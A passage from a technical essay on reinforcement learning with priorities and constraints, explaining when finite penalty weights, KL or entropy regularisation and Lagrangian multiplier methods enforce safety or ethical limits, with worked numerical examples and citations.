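*Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for controllers that repeatedly plan a vehicle's next few seconds. It calls the two penalties a *hinge* and a *squared hinge*. A hinge has a nonzero slope as soon as the vehicle crosses the boundary, so a large enough finite weight can hold the vehicle there. A squared hinge has zero slope at the boundary, so a small violation adds almost no penalty. If the other objectives push the vehicle against the boundary, the constraint's Lagrange multiplier λ is positive. No finite weight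 w on the squared hinge then enforces the limit exactly, and the overshoot is about λ/(2w). In one example, a vehicle tries to reach position 10 but should stay below position 3. Here λ is 15.5, so even a weight of 80 leaves an overshoot of about 0.1.

Operations researchers have long known that converting to a single objective can fail. Hajieghrary and colleagues credit Sherali and Soyster's 1983 paper with counterexamples in which no finite weight works. They contrast these with their own result, where the cause is a common choice of penalty rather than an unusual problem. Linear programmes always have a finite weight that works because every edge of their achievable set is straight. With nonlinear objectives or constraints, whether a weight exists has to be checked case by case, using the ratio.

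The practical effect may be small. In a driving simulator, Hajieghrary and colleagues replaced the hinge with a squared hinge and found significantly more violations of comfort rules, which had the lowest priority, but no statistically detectable change in violations of safety rules. The squared version also used weights ten times as large, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalty's shape.

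A designer can sometimes restore an exact weight by changing the penalty. If the robot at the cliff loses one unit of priority reward for each radian it turns away from north, the ratio is sin t/t, which never exceeds 1, so any weight above 1 makes it step due north. This change is safe if some policy is certain to incur no penalty, because the best policies are then the same under either penalty. If every policy risks a penalty, the change may alter the priority. For example, an agent that always stops half a metre past the line has the same average overshoot as one that stops a whole metre past it half the time, but under the squared penalty the second agent's average is twice as high.

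### Infinitely many policies

A factory controller can release no waste at all, or a dose of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Releasing a dose saves money in proportion to its size, and the harm grows with the square of the dose. The dose 1/n has the value vector (1/n, −1/n²), and releasing nothing has (0, 0), which is the lexicographic optimum. The ratio for the dose 1/n is

(1/n) / (1/n²) = n,

so no weight is large enough. At a whole-number weight w, the controller releases a dose of 1/(2w), for example 1/20 at a weight of 10. The edges of the achievable set are all straight here, but it has infinitely many corners, which crowd together towards (0, 0) and become flatter as they do.

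If the equipment could not measure doses smaller than 1/1000, the problem would be finite, so the finite theorem would apply again and the threshold weight would be 1,000. A more precise instrument would raise the threshold.

A suitable weight can exist even when there are infinitely many policies. If the harm were proportional to the dose, every ratio would be 1 and any weight above 1 would work. Sugishita and Carvalho allow infinitely many feasible points in their linear programmes and also discuss an extension to problems whose solutions must be whole numbers.

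If there are infinitely many states, a problem with only two actions can have no suitable weight. Suppose a kitchen robot can serve a hot dish now or wait another step, and each step of waiting halves the risk of a burn. With a discount factor of 0.7, serving after k steps adds 0.7^k to the task value and subtracts 0.7^k · 0.5^k from the priority value. The ratio of the gain to the loss is 2^k, which grows without limit. The lexicographically optimal policy is never to serve the dish, because some risk always remains, but any finite weight makes the robot serve it eventually. At a weight of 1,000, the robot serves it after twelve steps, when the risk has fallen to 1 in 4,096 of its original level. Most diners would prefer this to never being served. If the dish stopped cooling after twenty steps, there would be finitely many states, and the robot would never serve the dish at weights above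 a threshold of 2^20, or 1,048,576.

### Training that rewards randomness or closeness to a reference

Many training methods penalise an agent for straying from a *reference policy*, such as the policy it had before training. The usual penalty is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. In a problem with a single decision, the agent then maximises

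Σ π(a) [r_0(a) + w r_e(a)] − b Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)],

where π(a) is the probability that it takes action a, π_ref(a) is the reference policy's probability for that action, r_0(a) and r_e(a) are the action's two rewards, and b > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the optimum, define the policy

π*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp[(r_0(a) + w r_e(a))/b] / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r_0(a) + w r_e(a) = b ln[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] + b ln Z. Substituting this into the agent's objective leaves

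b ln Z − b Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π*(a)].

The first term does not depend on the agent's policy. The sum in the second term is the divergence of π from π*, which is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. Because an exponential is never zero, any violation that has positive probability under the reference policy also has positive probability under π* at every finite weight.

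For example, suppose the reference policy commits a violation one time in ten, the violation earns 1 unit of task reward and costs 1 unit of priority reward, and b = 0.5. Without the divergence penalty, any weight above 1 would eliminate the violation. With the penalty, a weight of exactly 1 leaves it at 10%, because the two rewards cancel and the agent simply copies the reference. At a weight of 5, the odds of a violation are

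(0.1/0.9) · exp[(1 − 5)/0.5] = 0.000037,

or about 4 in 100,000. Each further unit of weight divides the odds by about 7.4. Reducing them to one in a million takes a weight of 6.8. If b were 5 instead of 0.5, it would take a weight of 59.

The cause is again a ratio without an upper limit, not the number of policies, since there are only two actions here. If we count the divergence penalty as part of the task objective, a policy that commits the violation with a small probability q gains roughly b ln(1/q) units of this combined objective for each unit of priority value it gives up. This ratio grows without limit as q approaches zero, but only logarithmically, which is why violations become rare so quickly as the weight rises.

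If the reference policy never commits the violation, the trained policy never does either, even when the priority weight is zero. The guarantee then comes from the reference policy rather than the weight.

If the reference policy chooses all actions with equal probability, the divergence equals a constant minus the *entropy* of the agent's policy, which measures how random the policy is, so penalising divergence rewards randomness. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of training in problems with many steps, where the agent is penalised for entering a failure state. An earlier paper, *Safe Value Functions* (2021), showed that without the entropy reward, there is always a finite penalty that makes the optimal policy avoid failure whenever possible, and any larger penalty also works. The 2025 paper shows that this no longer holds with an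 entropy reward, because the optimal policy takes every available action with positive probability, including actions that lead to failure.

They also prove that, for any tolerance, a large enough finite penalty keeps the probability of each action that makes failure unavoidable below that tolerance. Such a penalty also brings the probabilities of the safe actions as close as desired to those of the best perfectly safe policy. Above some finite penalty, the *mode* of the policy, which always takes the most likely action, is completely safe, so a designer can train with randomness and remove it before deployment. In the single-decision example, if the reference policy committed the violation nine times in ten, the mode would avoid it at any weight above 1 + 0.5 ln 9, or about 2.1.

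Randomness in training also has a benefit. In a grid world with a cliff, Massiani and colleagues found that a larger entropy reward moved the agent's most likely path away from the edge but made the trip longer. They then trained a simulated pendulum and a one-legged hopping robot without disturbances, and tested the modes of the learned policies with random noise added to the actions. Policies trained with a larger entropy reward withstood more noise. An agent with a strict priority and no entropy reward might walk right along the edge, since any step that does not fall counts as perfectly safe. But the penalty has to rise with the entropy reward, or the entropy reward outweighs it. Too large an entropy reward can also stop the agent from doing its task, and some of the hopping robots learned to stand still.

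### When penalties and praise conflict

The theorem of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assumes that some policy maximises both the normative value V_N and the evaluative value V_E. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot can bring a patient urgent medicine in time only by running a red light. Running the light has (V_N, V_E) = (−10, 12), and waiting has (0, 0). Waiting maximises V_N, while running the light maximises V_E, so neither policy is "ethical" as the theorem defines the word.

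If both parts have the same weight w, running the light scores −10w + 12w = 2w more than waiting, before counting the task reward. Raising w only increases this advantage. Because the problem is finite, a threshold weight exists for the sum V_N + V_E, and above it every optimal policy runs the light.

Separate weights can produce either behaviour. If running the light also gains 3 units of task value, the robot waits exactly when 10 w_N > 12 w_E + 3. With w_E = 1, it waits for any w_N above 1.5. The designer must therefore decide whether norms or praise come first, a moral question that the definition of an ethical policy leaves open. Many people would want the robot to run the light if the road was clear, while others would worry about a machine that breaks rules whenever it expects enough praise.

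Under a common weight, whether the optimal policy respects the priority depends on incidental choices of numbers. If the designer had valued the delivery at 9 instead of 12, the robot would wait at any weight above 3. The choice of discount factor can also change the result. Suppose one violation carries a penalty of 10 now and allows the agent to earn 1 unit of praise at every step from now on. At a discount factor of 0.7, the praise is worth 3.3, so the agent avoids the violation. At 0.95, the praise is worth 20, so the agent commits it.

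### How close a finite weight comes

Even when no weight is exact, a large one is often nearly right. Let B be the highest task value of any policy, and let U and M be the task and priority values of the lexicographic optimum, as before. If a policy p is optimal at weight w, it scores at least as much as the lexicographic optimum:

V_0(p) + w V_e(p) ≥ U + wM.

Rearranging this gives

M − V_e(p) ≤ [V_0(p) − U]/w ≤ (B − U)/w.

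If task values have an upper limit, the shortfall in the priority is therefore at most (B − U)/w, for any number of policies and any shape of achievable set. The same inequality shows that V_0(p) is never below U, so an agent that departs from the lexicographic optimum does better on the task and slightly worse on the priority.

The actual shortfall is often much smaller than the bound. It depends on how quickly the ratio grows near the lexicographic optimum:

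| Problem | Ratio near the optimum | Shortfall in V_e at weight w | At w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step away from the cliff | about 2/t | about 1/(2w²) | 0.005 |
| Squared penalty for crossing the line | 1/d | 1/(4w²) | 0.0025 |
| Doses of waste | n | 1/(4w²) | 0.0025 |
| Reference policy, b = 0.5 | about 0.5 ln(1/q) | about 0.8 · exp(−2w) | 0.000000002 |

An agent can fall only slightly short on the priority and still do the task differently from the lexicographic optimum. Suppose the available policies have the value vectors (1, −1/n) for n = 1, 2, 3, …, plus the lexicographic optimum at (0, 0). At any weight w, the scores 1 − w/n approach 1 without reaching it, so no policy is optimal for the weighted sum. An agent whose score is close to 1 has a V_e near zero but a task value of 1, compared with 0 for the lexicographic optimum. This happens because policies come arbitrarily close to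 the point (1, 0) but none attains it. It cannot happen if the achievable set is bounded and includes its boundary. In that case, as the weight grows, the optimal value vectors can only approach a point with V_e = M and V_0 ≥ U, and the lexicographic optimum is the only such point.

Geoffrion notes more generally that when the objectives are continuous and concave on a closed convex set, the outcome of every improper point is a limit of outcomes of proper ones. A designer with a lexicographic priority wants this convergence, but researchers who want to avoid extreme trade-offs regard it as a hazard. *On a Practical Notion of Geoffrion Proper Optimality in Multicriteria Optimization* shows that approximately proper solutions can converge to solutions with unbounded trade-offs, and tightens the definition to prevent this.

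*A Non-Archimedean Interior Point Method for Solving Lexicographic Multi-Objective Quadratic Programming Problems* (2021) proves that any lexicographic problem is equivalent to a single-objective one if the weights may be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. If the task reward is multiplied by an infinitesimal, no ordinary gain on the task can make up for an ordinary loss on the priority. Standard learning algorithms use ordinary numbers, so infinitesimal weights require special arithmetic.

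Whether a near miss is acceptable depends on what the priority measures. At a weight of 100, the robot at the cliff ends its step 0.05 millimetres closer to the edge than it could have, which hardly matters. A violation probability of 4 in 100,000 is small for a single choice, but an agent that faces the same choice 10,000 times has a 31% chance of at least one violation. For the robot at the red light, a larger weight does not help. The bound on the shortfall still holds, but the policy that attains M runs the light.

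## What if the priority is a limit to meet and not a goal to maximise?

Many priorities only have to reach a certain level. A wireless network should carry as much data as possible while its average connectivity stays above a target rate, and nobody gains much from connectivity far above it. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, use this example to introduce the *constrained MDP*. The agent still has two rewards, but its aim is now to

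maximise V_0 subject to V_e ≥ c,

where c is the limit.

In the drawing of the achievable set, the limit is a horizontal line at height c, and the best policy is the point furthest to the right on or above it. Unless the line passes through a corner of the polygon, this point usually lies partway along an edge. A weighted sum cannot single out such a point, because its optimal policies are either a single corner or a whole edge.

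A designer who knows the transition probabilities does not need a weight. The limit adds one linear inequality to the linear programme for an MDP, and a standard solver finds the best discounted counts x(s, a). Szepesvári (2020) explains in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* how to get a policy from these counts by dividing the count for each action by the total count for its state, which gives the probability of taking that action there. Weights matter because most learning algorithms run without the transition probabilities and accept only one reward.

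### The multiplier as a weight

The usual way to reduce a constrained problem to a single reward is to form the *Lagrangian*,

L(π, w) = V_0(π) + w [V_e(π) − c],

where w ≥ 0 is the *Lagrange multiplier*. The term wc is the same for every policy, so the policies that maximise L are the ones that maximise V_0 + w V_e. The multiplier is a priority weight under another name.

Let H(w) be the highest value of L at weight w. For a policy that meets the limit, the bracket is not negative, so L is at least V_0. H(w) is therefore never below P, the best task value that the limit allows. *Strong duality* means that H(w) equals P at some weight. The drawing shows why this holds in a finite MDP. The achievable set is convex, so we can draw a straight line through the constrained optimum with the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weight.

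*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves strong duality for a general class of policies, and concludes that the constrained problem and the weighted sum track the same Pareto front. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove that, at the right weight, every constrained optimum also maximises the sum. This follows from the definitions, since a constrained optimum has L ≥ P, and P is the highest value of L at that weight. But other policies may also maximise the sum while violating the limit or doing the task badly, so strong duality does not guarantee that maximising the sum solves the constrained problem.

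Szepesvári argues that a weighted sum must often fail to solve the constrained problem. The weighted sum is a single reward, so some deterministic policy is optimal for it. If the constrained problem has no deterministic solution, this policy is wrong, and an algorithm may return it even with the perfect weight. A different fixed reward would not help either. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that no fixed reward for states and actions can express convex MDPs, a class that includes constrained MDPs.

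Strong duality can fail if the designer is unsure of the transition probabilities and wants the limit to hold for a range of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which H(w) stays above P at every weight. The gap closes when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Three policies and a limit

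Suppose an agent has three deterministic policies with value vectors A (10, 0), B (4, 4) and C (0, 10), and the limit is V_e ≥ 4. Their weighted sums are:

| Weight w | A | B | C | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 5 | A |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | A, C and all their mixtures |
| 1.1 | 10 | 8.4 | 11 | C |
| 2 | 10 | 12 | 20 | C |

If the agent is not allowed to randomise, B is the best policy, since A misses the limit and C has no task value. No weight selects B, because it beats A only at weights above 1.5 and beats C only at weights below 2/3.

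If the agent may randomise, it can follow A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. This gives (6, 4), which meets the limit exactly and has two more units of task value than B. H(w) falls from 10 at w = 0 to 6 at w = 1, then rises to 12 at w = 2, so its minimum equals the constrained optimum, as strong duality requires. But the 60:40 mixture is optimal only at w = 1, where every other mixture of A and C is also optimal. An algorithm using that weight may therefore return A, which ignores the priority.

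The weight also contains no information about the limit. If the designer raises the limit from 4 to 7, the best mixture becomes 30% A and 70% C, but the right weight is still 1.

Any weight above 1 makes the agent meet the limit in this example. In any finite MDP, a large enough weight does the same if some policy meets the limit, because every optimal policy then maximises V_e, and the maximum is at least c. But meeting the limit this way can reduce task value, and in this example C loses all of it. A designer who is unsure of the threshold can therefore safely choose a much larger weight when the priority is lexicographic, but doing so when the priority is a limit can make the agent useless for its task.

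The loss is often smaller when there are more policies to choose from. If we add a fourth policy D at (5.8, 4.3), it is the only optimum at weights between about 0.98 and 1.02. It meets the limit, and its task value is only 0.3 below the 6.1 that the best mixture now achieves. In a problem with thousands of policies, the corners may lie close together, so a well-chosen weight can come close to the constrained optimum without randomising. This may help explain why fixed penalties do well in practice. *Safe Value Functions* cites a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods met the limits and outperformed algorithms designed for constrained problems. The designer still has to find the right weight, and in this example the range that selects D is only 0.04 wide.

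### How much an agent has to randomise

With a single limit, the optimal policy of a constrained MDP needs to randomise in at most one state. The linear programme has one equation per state and one more for the limit, and a corner solution has no more positive counts than there are equations. Each state that the agent visits has at least one positive count, which leaves at most one extra. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with M limits, an optimal policy needs at most M more actions than a deterministic policy. *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a similar bound for long-run averages.

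Even a single random choice may be unacceptable. Szepesvári points out that choosing at random what a website's customers see, or what a self-driving car does, makes it harder to explain those decisions or hold anyone accountable for them. Pseudorandom numbers make the decisions reproducible but do not solve these problems.

A designer who insists on a deterministic policy wants B, but B may be hard to find. Szepesvári recounts a proof by Eugene Feinberg that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any deterministic policy meets a given set of limits. In an example with N cities joined by one-way roads, the agent earns 1 unit each time it leaves its home city. If it returns home every N steps, its value is 1/(1 − γ^N). Two limits, one a minimum and the other a maximum, can require the value to equal this amount. A deterministic agent meets both only if it visits every city exactly once before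 returning home, and deciding whether such a tour exists is an NP-complete problem.

The best policy can also depend on where the agent is likely to start. In another of Szepesvári's examples, an agent that starts on the right earns 1 unit of each reward. An agent that starts on the left can stay and earn nothing, or move right, which earns 1 unit of task reward and loses 1 unit of priority reward. Only the first step counts, and the limit is V_e ≥ 0. If 60% of runs start on the left, the other 40% produce a priority surplus of 0.4, so the agent can move in two thirds of the runs that start on the left. If 80% start on the left, it can move in only a quarter of them. If every run starts on the left, it must never move. The right weight is 1 in the first two cases, and at that weight moving and staying score the same.

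With a single reward, one policy is best from every starting state, but a limit on an average lets good behaviour in one place offset bad behaviour in another. Some designers would find this reasonable when the priority is connectivity, but few would when it is honesty.

### A penalty that makes every policy optimal

*Safe Value Functions* gives an example in which all policies score the same under the right weight. An agent in a safe state can stay there for no reward or enter a failure state for a reward of 1. After a failure, it receives a penalty p. The discount factor is 0.1, and the designer accepts a discounted risk of failure of at most 0.01.

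If the agent chooses failure with probability q, both its task value and its discounted risk are 0.1q. The best policy within the limit therefore has q = 0.1. The penalty arrives one step after the reward, so the penalised value is

0.1q (1 − 0.1p).

At any penalty below 10, the agent always fails, and at any penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, the expression is zero for every q, so every policy is optimal, from always staying safe to always failing. Strong duality gives this same penalty of 10 for every positive risk limit below 0.1, so a designer who cuts the acceptable risk from 0.01 to 0.001 would train on the same reward as before.

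If the acceptable risk is zero, the problem disappears. Risk is never negative, so its average can be zero only if no run ends in failure. The limit then applies to each run separately, and the designer could enforce it by deleting every action that makes failure unavoidable. This leaves an ordinary MDP with one reward, which has a deterministic optimal policy that does not depend on where the agent is likely to start. A large enough finite penalty has the same effect as deleting the actions.

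In the drawing, the limit is then a horizontal line through the lexicographic optimum. This optimum is a corner that a range of weights selects, so the designer does not have to find one exact weight.

A limit that passes through a lower corner works as well, as in the Public Civility Game:

| Limit | Best policy | Weights at which it is the only optimum |
|---|---|---|
| V_e ≥ 2.4 | Ethical | above 0.70 |
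| V_e ≥ 1 | Ethical in 5 runs out of 12, otherwise Regimented | none |
| V_e ≥ 0 | Regimented | between 0.24 and 0.70 |
| V_e ≥ −1 | Regimented in 9 runs out of 10, otherwise Unethical | none |

### Adapting the weight during training

Szepesvári compares the weight to an opponent in rock, paper, scissors who plays each move a third of the time. Every strategy has the same expected winnings against this opponent, but only a player who also randomises evenly is safe if the opponent starts to adapt. Similarly, the right policy for a constrained MDP would still be best if someone were free to change the weight in response.

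This suggests an algorithm that changes the weight as the agent learns. After each round of training, it sets

new w = max(0, w − η [V_e − c]),

where η is a small step size. The weight goes up if the agent missed the limit and down if it exceeded it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned price of violation, and notes that standard algorithms need only small changes to their code to use it.

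Suppose that η = 0.05, the initial weight is 0.95, and the agent in the example with A, B and C finds an optimal policy in every round:

| Round | Weight | Policy | V_e − 4 | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | A | −4 | +0.20 |
| 2 | 1.15 | C | +6 | −0.30 |
| 3 | 0.85 | A | −4 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 1.05 | C | +6 | −0.30 |
| 5 | 0.75 | A | −4 | +0.20 |

The weight is then back at 0.95 and the cycle repeats. The agent follows A in three rounds out of five and C in the other two, which is exactly the 60:40 mixture. This is expected because, if the weight stays within bounds, its rises and falls must cancel out over time, so the average V_e must approach the limit. But the agent never settles on a good policy, and whenever training stops, the result is either A or C.

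Szepesvári argues that the policy keeps jumping between deterministic extremes because the weight in most papers changes slowly and the agent adapts fully to each new value. Szepesvári proposes changing the weight quickly and the policy slowly instead. In a simulation with one state and two actions, the policy then converged to the correct mixture, though slowly and with oscillations.

In practice, some of the oscillation comes instead from lag in the weight. The weight is a running total of past shortfalls, so it keeps rising until the agent is back at the limit, and by then it is too high. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, attribute frequent violations partly to this lag. An earlier remedy by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel adds terms that respond to the current shortfall and to how fast it is changing. Zhang and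 colleagues add a mechanism from control engineering that is more robust to disturbances, and report up to 74% fewer violations. A better controller can reduce the lag, but an agent that always picks a deterministic optimum will still alternate between A and C because the controller cannot break the tie between them.

To prevent good behaviour in one state from offsetting violations in another, a designer can give each state its own limit and weight. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this makes the oscillation worse when a neural network supplies the weights, in part because the network also assigns high weights to safe states near a hazard. The paper proposes a stabilised version and proves that its weights converge under standard assumptions.

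### Averaging policies and remembering the shortfall

Since the average over training is right, one remedy is to save the policy from every round and deploy one at random. Many theoretical guarantees for adaptive weights apply only to this *mixture policy*. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing every policy takes a lot of memory and that the policy drawn at random may violate the limit badly.

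The second objection is more serious the less often the agent draws a policy. If a company draws one policy for a whole fleet of robots, there is a 60% chance that it deploys A and every robot ignores the priority. If each robot draws again before each run, violations average out over the fleet, although six runs in ten still have a V_e of zero. Averaging the policies' parameters instead of storing every policy does not work in general. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the guarantee is for an average of policies, and a neural network with averaged parameters can behave quite differently.

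Their own solution is to keep adapting the weight after training. They add the weight to the state, so the agent learns one policy for every weight it may encounter. Once deployed, the agent keeps a running total of how far it has fallen short of the limit and uses it to set the weight. When the shortfall grows, the agent switches to behaviour that reduces it.

They illustrate this with a monitoring problem in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region, and the goal is to spend as much time as possible at the base. From the base it can go to either region, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing between the available actions with equal probability is optimal for this constrained problem. The weighted sum instead gives each region a weight. If both weights are below 1, the best policy for the sum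 spends half its time at the base. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the region with that weight forever. If both equal 1, every policy is optimal for the sum.

An agent can use memory here instead of randomising. If it repeats the sequence base, first region, first region, base, second region, second region, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place. An agent that tracks its shortfall finds similar patterns by itself. In the experiment, none of the policies it switched between met the limits alone, but the average over all of them did. An ordinary adaptive method also met the limits on average, but after the weight for one region passed 1, it needed about 8,000 more rounds to relearn the appropriate behaviour, and the shortfall grew in the meantime. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs met their requirements.

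Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, with probability one, the agent's long-run average reward meets every limit, provided that rewards are bounded, some policy exceeds every limit, and estimates of each policy's performance are accurate. The long-run task reward is at most ηB²/2 below the optimum, where η is the step size and B bounds how far a single reward can be from its limit. The guarantee is stronger than usual because it covers the individual run, not only an average over many runs.

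It is also a guarantee about the long run, which suits monitoring much better than safety, because an agent can return to a region it has neglected but can't undo driving off a cliff. A shop robot required to pay for 95% of the items it takes would pay until it had built up a surplus above that limit, then steal until the surplus was gone.

A stricter variant puts the remaining budget for violations into the state and forbids the agent to exceed it. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and others, in which the reward becomes minus infinity once the budget runs out. This turns a limit on an average into a rule that every run must obey, so it resembles the zero-risk case, where penalties work. The 2026 paper uses a bounded penalty instead, which makes it possible to bound how much task reward the agent loses and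 how far it exceeds the limit while learning.

### Training one policy that meets the limit

Most practitioners deploy the policy they have when training ends. Researchers have therefore recently looked for methods whose final policy comes with a guarantee, a property known as *last-iterate convergence*. These methods have to break the tie between A, C and their mixtures, which they do by making the objective curved.

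The augmented Lagrangian method of Lu and colleagues adds a squared penalty for missing the limit. At w = 1 and a penalty strength of 1, the scores in the example become 2 for A, 8 for B, 4.5 for C and 10 for the 60:40 mixture, which is now the only optimum. With a squared penalty alone, the policy would still miss the limit slightly, and the multiplier corrects this. The objective is no longer a weighted sum of rewards because the square applies to the policy's average V_e, so the reward for each step changes with the policy. In tests on simulated robots, the method performed comparably to strong existing algorithms.

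An entropy reward helps here, although it prevents a finite weight from enforcing a strict priority exactly. Suppose the agent chooses once between A, B and C and receives an entropy reward of strength 0.5. Its optimal probabilities are proportional to exp[(V_0 + w V_e)/0.5], so each weight has exactly one optimal policy. At w = 0.98, the agent chooses A 59.3% of the time, B 0.9% and C 39.8%, which gives a V_e of 4.01 and a V_0 of 5.97. It meets the limit and loses only 0.03 units of task value. The weight now depends on the limit too, since w = 1 gives a V_e of about 5. A weaker entropy reward would sacrifice less task value but make V_e more sensitive to small errors in the weight.

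*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) used this kind of regularisation and gave a faster method that takes a trial step before each real one. Its convergence rate depends on constants that may be extremely large. In October 2026, Lu and colleagues proved stronger results with an entropy reward and a small penalty on the weight. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5 policy updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the final policy within ε of the optimum on both the task and the limit. The augmented Lagrangian method that the same team published in May needs on the order of 1/ε^6. Halving the error therefore multiplies the bound by about 11 instead of 64. The new result also drops the assumption that the agent may start in any state. They have tested the method only on small problems and leave large control tasks to future work.

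These proofs assume that some policy exceeds the limit by a positive margin. Lu and colleagues derive an upper bound on the multiplier that is inversely proportional to this margin, so the bound goes to infinity as c approaches M, the highest V_e of any policy. At c = M there is no margin, and the proofs no longer apply. But a finite MDP doesn't need an adaptive method in that case, because any fixed weight above w* is enough.

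## How large must the weight be, and what sets its size?

A weight of 0.71 is enough in the civility game, but other problems that are just as small need weights in the thousands or millions. The proof for finite MDPs showed that w* is the largest ratio of task value gained to priority value lost among the policies that fall short of the priority, so it is large if the gain is large or the loss is small. A large gain is easy to notice. If a robot can earn 500 units by cheating once, its designer will expect to need a penalty of about that size. A small loss is easier to overlook, because a serious violation adds very little to V_e if it is unlikely or comes late.

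### Rare harm and delayed harm

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a shortcut around a blind corner. The shortcut earns 1 extra unit of task reward, but with probability q the robot hits someone, which costs 1 unit of priority reward. On average the shortcut loses q units of priority value, so

w* = 1/q.

If a collision is certain, any weight above 1 keeps the robot away from the corner, but if only one trip in 10,000 ends in a collision, the weight has to exceed 10,000. The weight thus sets the agent's tolerance for risk, since an agent with weight w takes a one-unit gain whenever the chance of a one-unit violation is below 1/w.

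Safeguards raise the threshold. Suppose the shortcut always caused a collision until the warehouse installed a sensor, an alarm and an emergency brake, each of which fails independently one time in 100. A collision now requires all three to fail, so q is one in a million and w* rises from 1 to 1,000,000. The shortcut is now far safer for the staff, but a robot trained with a weight of 1,000, which used to avoid it, now takes it every time and relies on the safeguards to prevent a collision.

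The loss in priority value is a difference between two policies, so it can be small even when both are dangerous. If a fast surgical technique injures 5.01% of patients and a slow one injures 5%, the fast technique loses only 0.0001 units of priority value. A strict priority requires the slow technique, but an agent that gains 1 unit of task reward by working fast will choose the slow one only if the weight is above 10,000.

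Now suppose the harm is certain but arrives T steps after the gain. V_e counts it at γ^T of its face value, so

w* = γ^(−T).

For a delay of 50 steps, this is about 194 at a discount factor of 0.9, but only 1.65 at a discount factor of 0.99. If the harm is both rare and delayed, the two factors multiply:

| Probability of harm | Delay in steps | w* at γ = 0.9 | w* at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
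| 0.01 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 194 | 1.65 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 19,403 | 165 |

The two cases differ morally. A rare collision does less harm on average than a certain one, and a designer may reasonably decide that some risks are small enough to accept. But a delayed harm is as bad as an immediate one for the person who suffers it. It counts for less only because of the discount factor, which the designer may have chosen to suit the task.

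Raising the discount factor reduces the problem but does not always remove it, because it also increases the value of gains that continue over time. If the violation earns 1 unit at every step until the harm arrives 50 steps later, w* is 1,930 at a discount factor of 0.9, 65 at 0.99, and 50 without discounting.

Another remedy is to penalise the cause instead of the result. *Safe Value Functions* recommends that if one hopeless state leads to another, the designer should penalise the first. If a factory releases waste that poisons a river 50 steps later, a penalty on the release itself doesn't have to be large enough to make up for the delay. This requires the designer to know in advance which actions lead to harm.

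### No weight works in every environment

Since q can be as small as we like, no single weight is large enough for all environments. For any weight w, consider an agent with two actions. One is safe and earns nothing. The other earns 1 unit of task reward and, with probability 1/(2w), costs 1 unit of priority reward. The risky action scores

1 − w · 1/(2w) = 1/2,

so the agent takes it. Delay leads to the same conclusion. At a weight of 1,000, a certain harm goes unprevented if it comes at least 66 steps after a one-unit gain at a discount factor of 0.9, or at least 688 steps after it at 0.99.

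These environments are finite, and all their rewards lie between −1 and 1, so neither a small number of states nor a limit on the rewards is enough to bound the weight. The finite theorem still holds because its weight can depend on the environment. A designer who wants to set the weight in advance has to know something about the environment, such as the smallest difference in risk between two policies or the longest delay before harm.

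An infinite penalty would work wherever the agent can avoid failure with certainty. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, treats a requirement never to fail as the limiting case of an infinite cost, or of a violation budget of zero. A filter enforces the requirement by replacing any action that could take the agent out of the region where it can stay safe forever. The filter depends only on whether an action carries any risk, so it excludes a risk of one in a million as easily as a risk of one in two. But someone must first work out the boundary of the safe region.

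Researchers have published several bounds on the penalty for failure, each based on different knowledge of the environment. A penalty of p is equivalent to a priority weight of p on a priority reward of −1 for failure.

### A bound from the time to failure

A car heading for a wall at high speed may be certain to crash several seconds before it does. *Safe Value Functions* divides an agent's states into those from which it can avoid failure forever and those from which every course of action ends in failure. The theorem assumes that the environment is deterministic, that rewards are bounded, and that there is a single time limit T_f within which every doomed state leads to failure, whatever the agent does. Any penalty above the following p* then makes every optimal policy avoid failure from every state where that is possible, and do the task as well as any safe policy can:

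p* = [R_U · (1 − γ^(T_f+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_out − R_in)/γ − V_min] / γ^(T_f).

Here R_U is the highest task reward available in a doomed state, and V_min is the lowest value that the best safe policy has from any safe state. R_out is the highest reward for an action that does not lead to a safe state, and R_in is the lowest reward for one that does. The bracket is an upper limit on how much task value the agent could gain by failing. Dividing by γ^(T_f) offsets the discount on a penalty that arrives T_f steps after the agent enters a doomed state. The formula is the ratio from the finite proof, with worst-case estimates of the gain in the numerator and the loss in the denominator.

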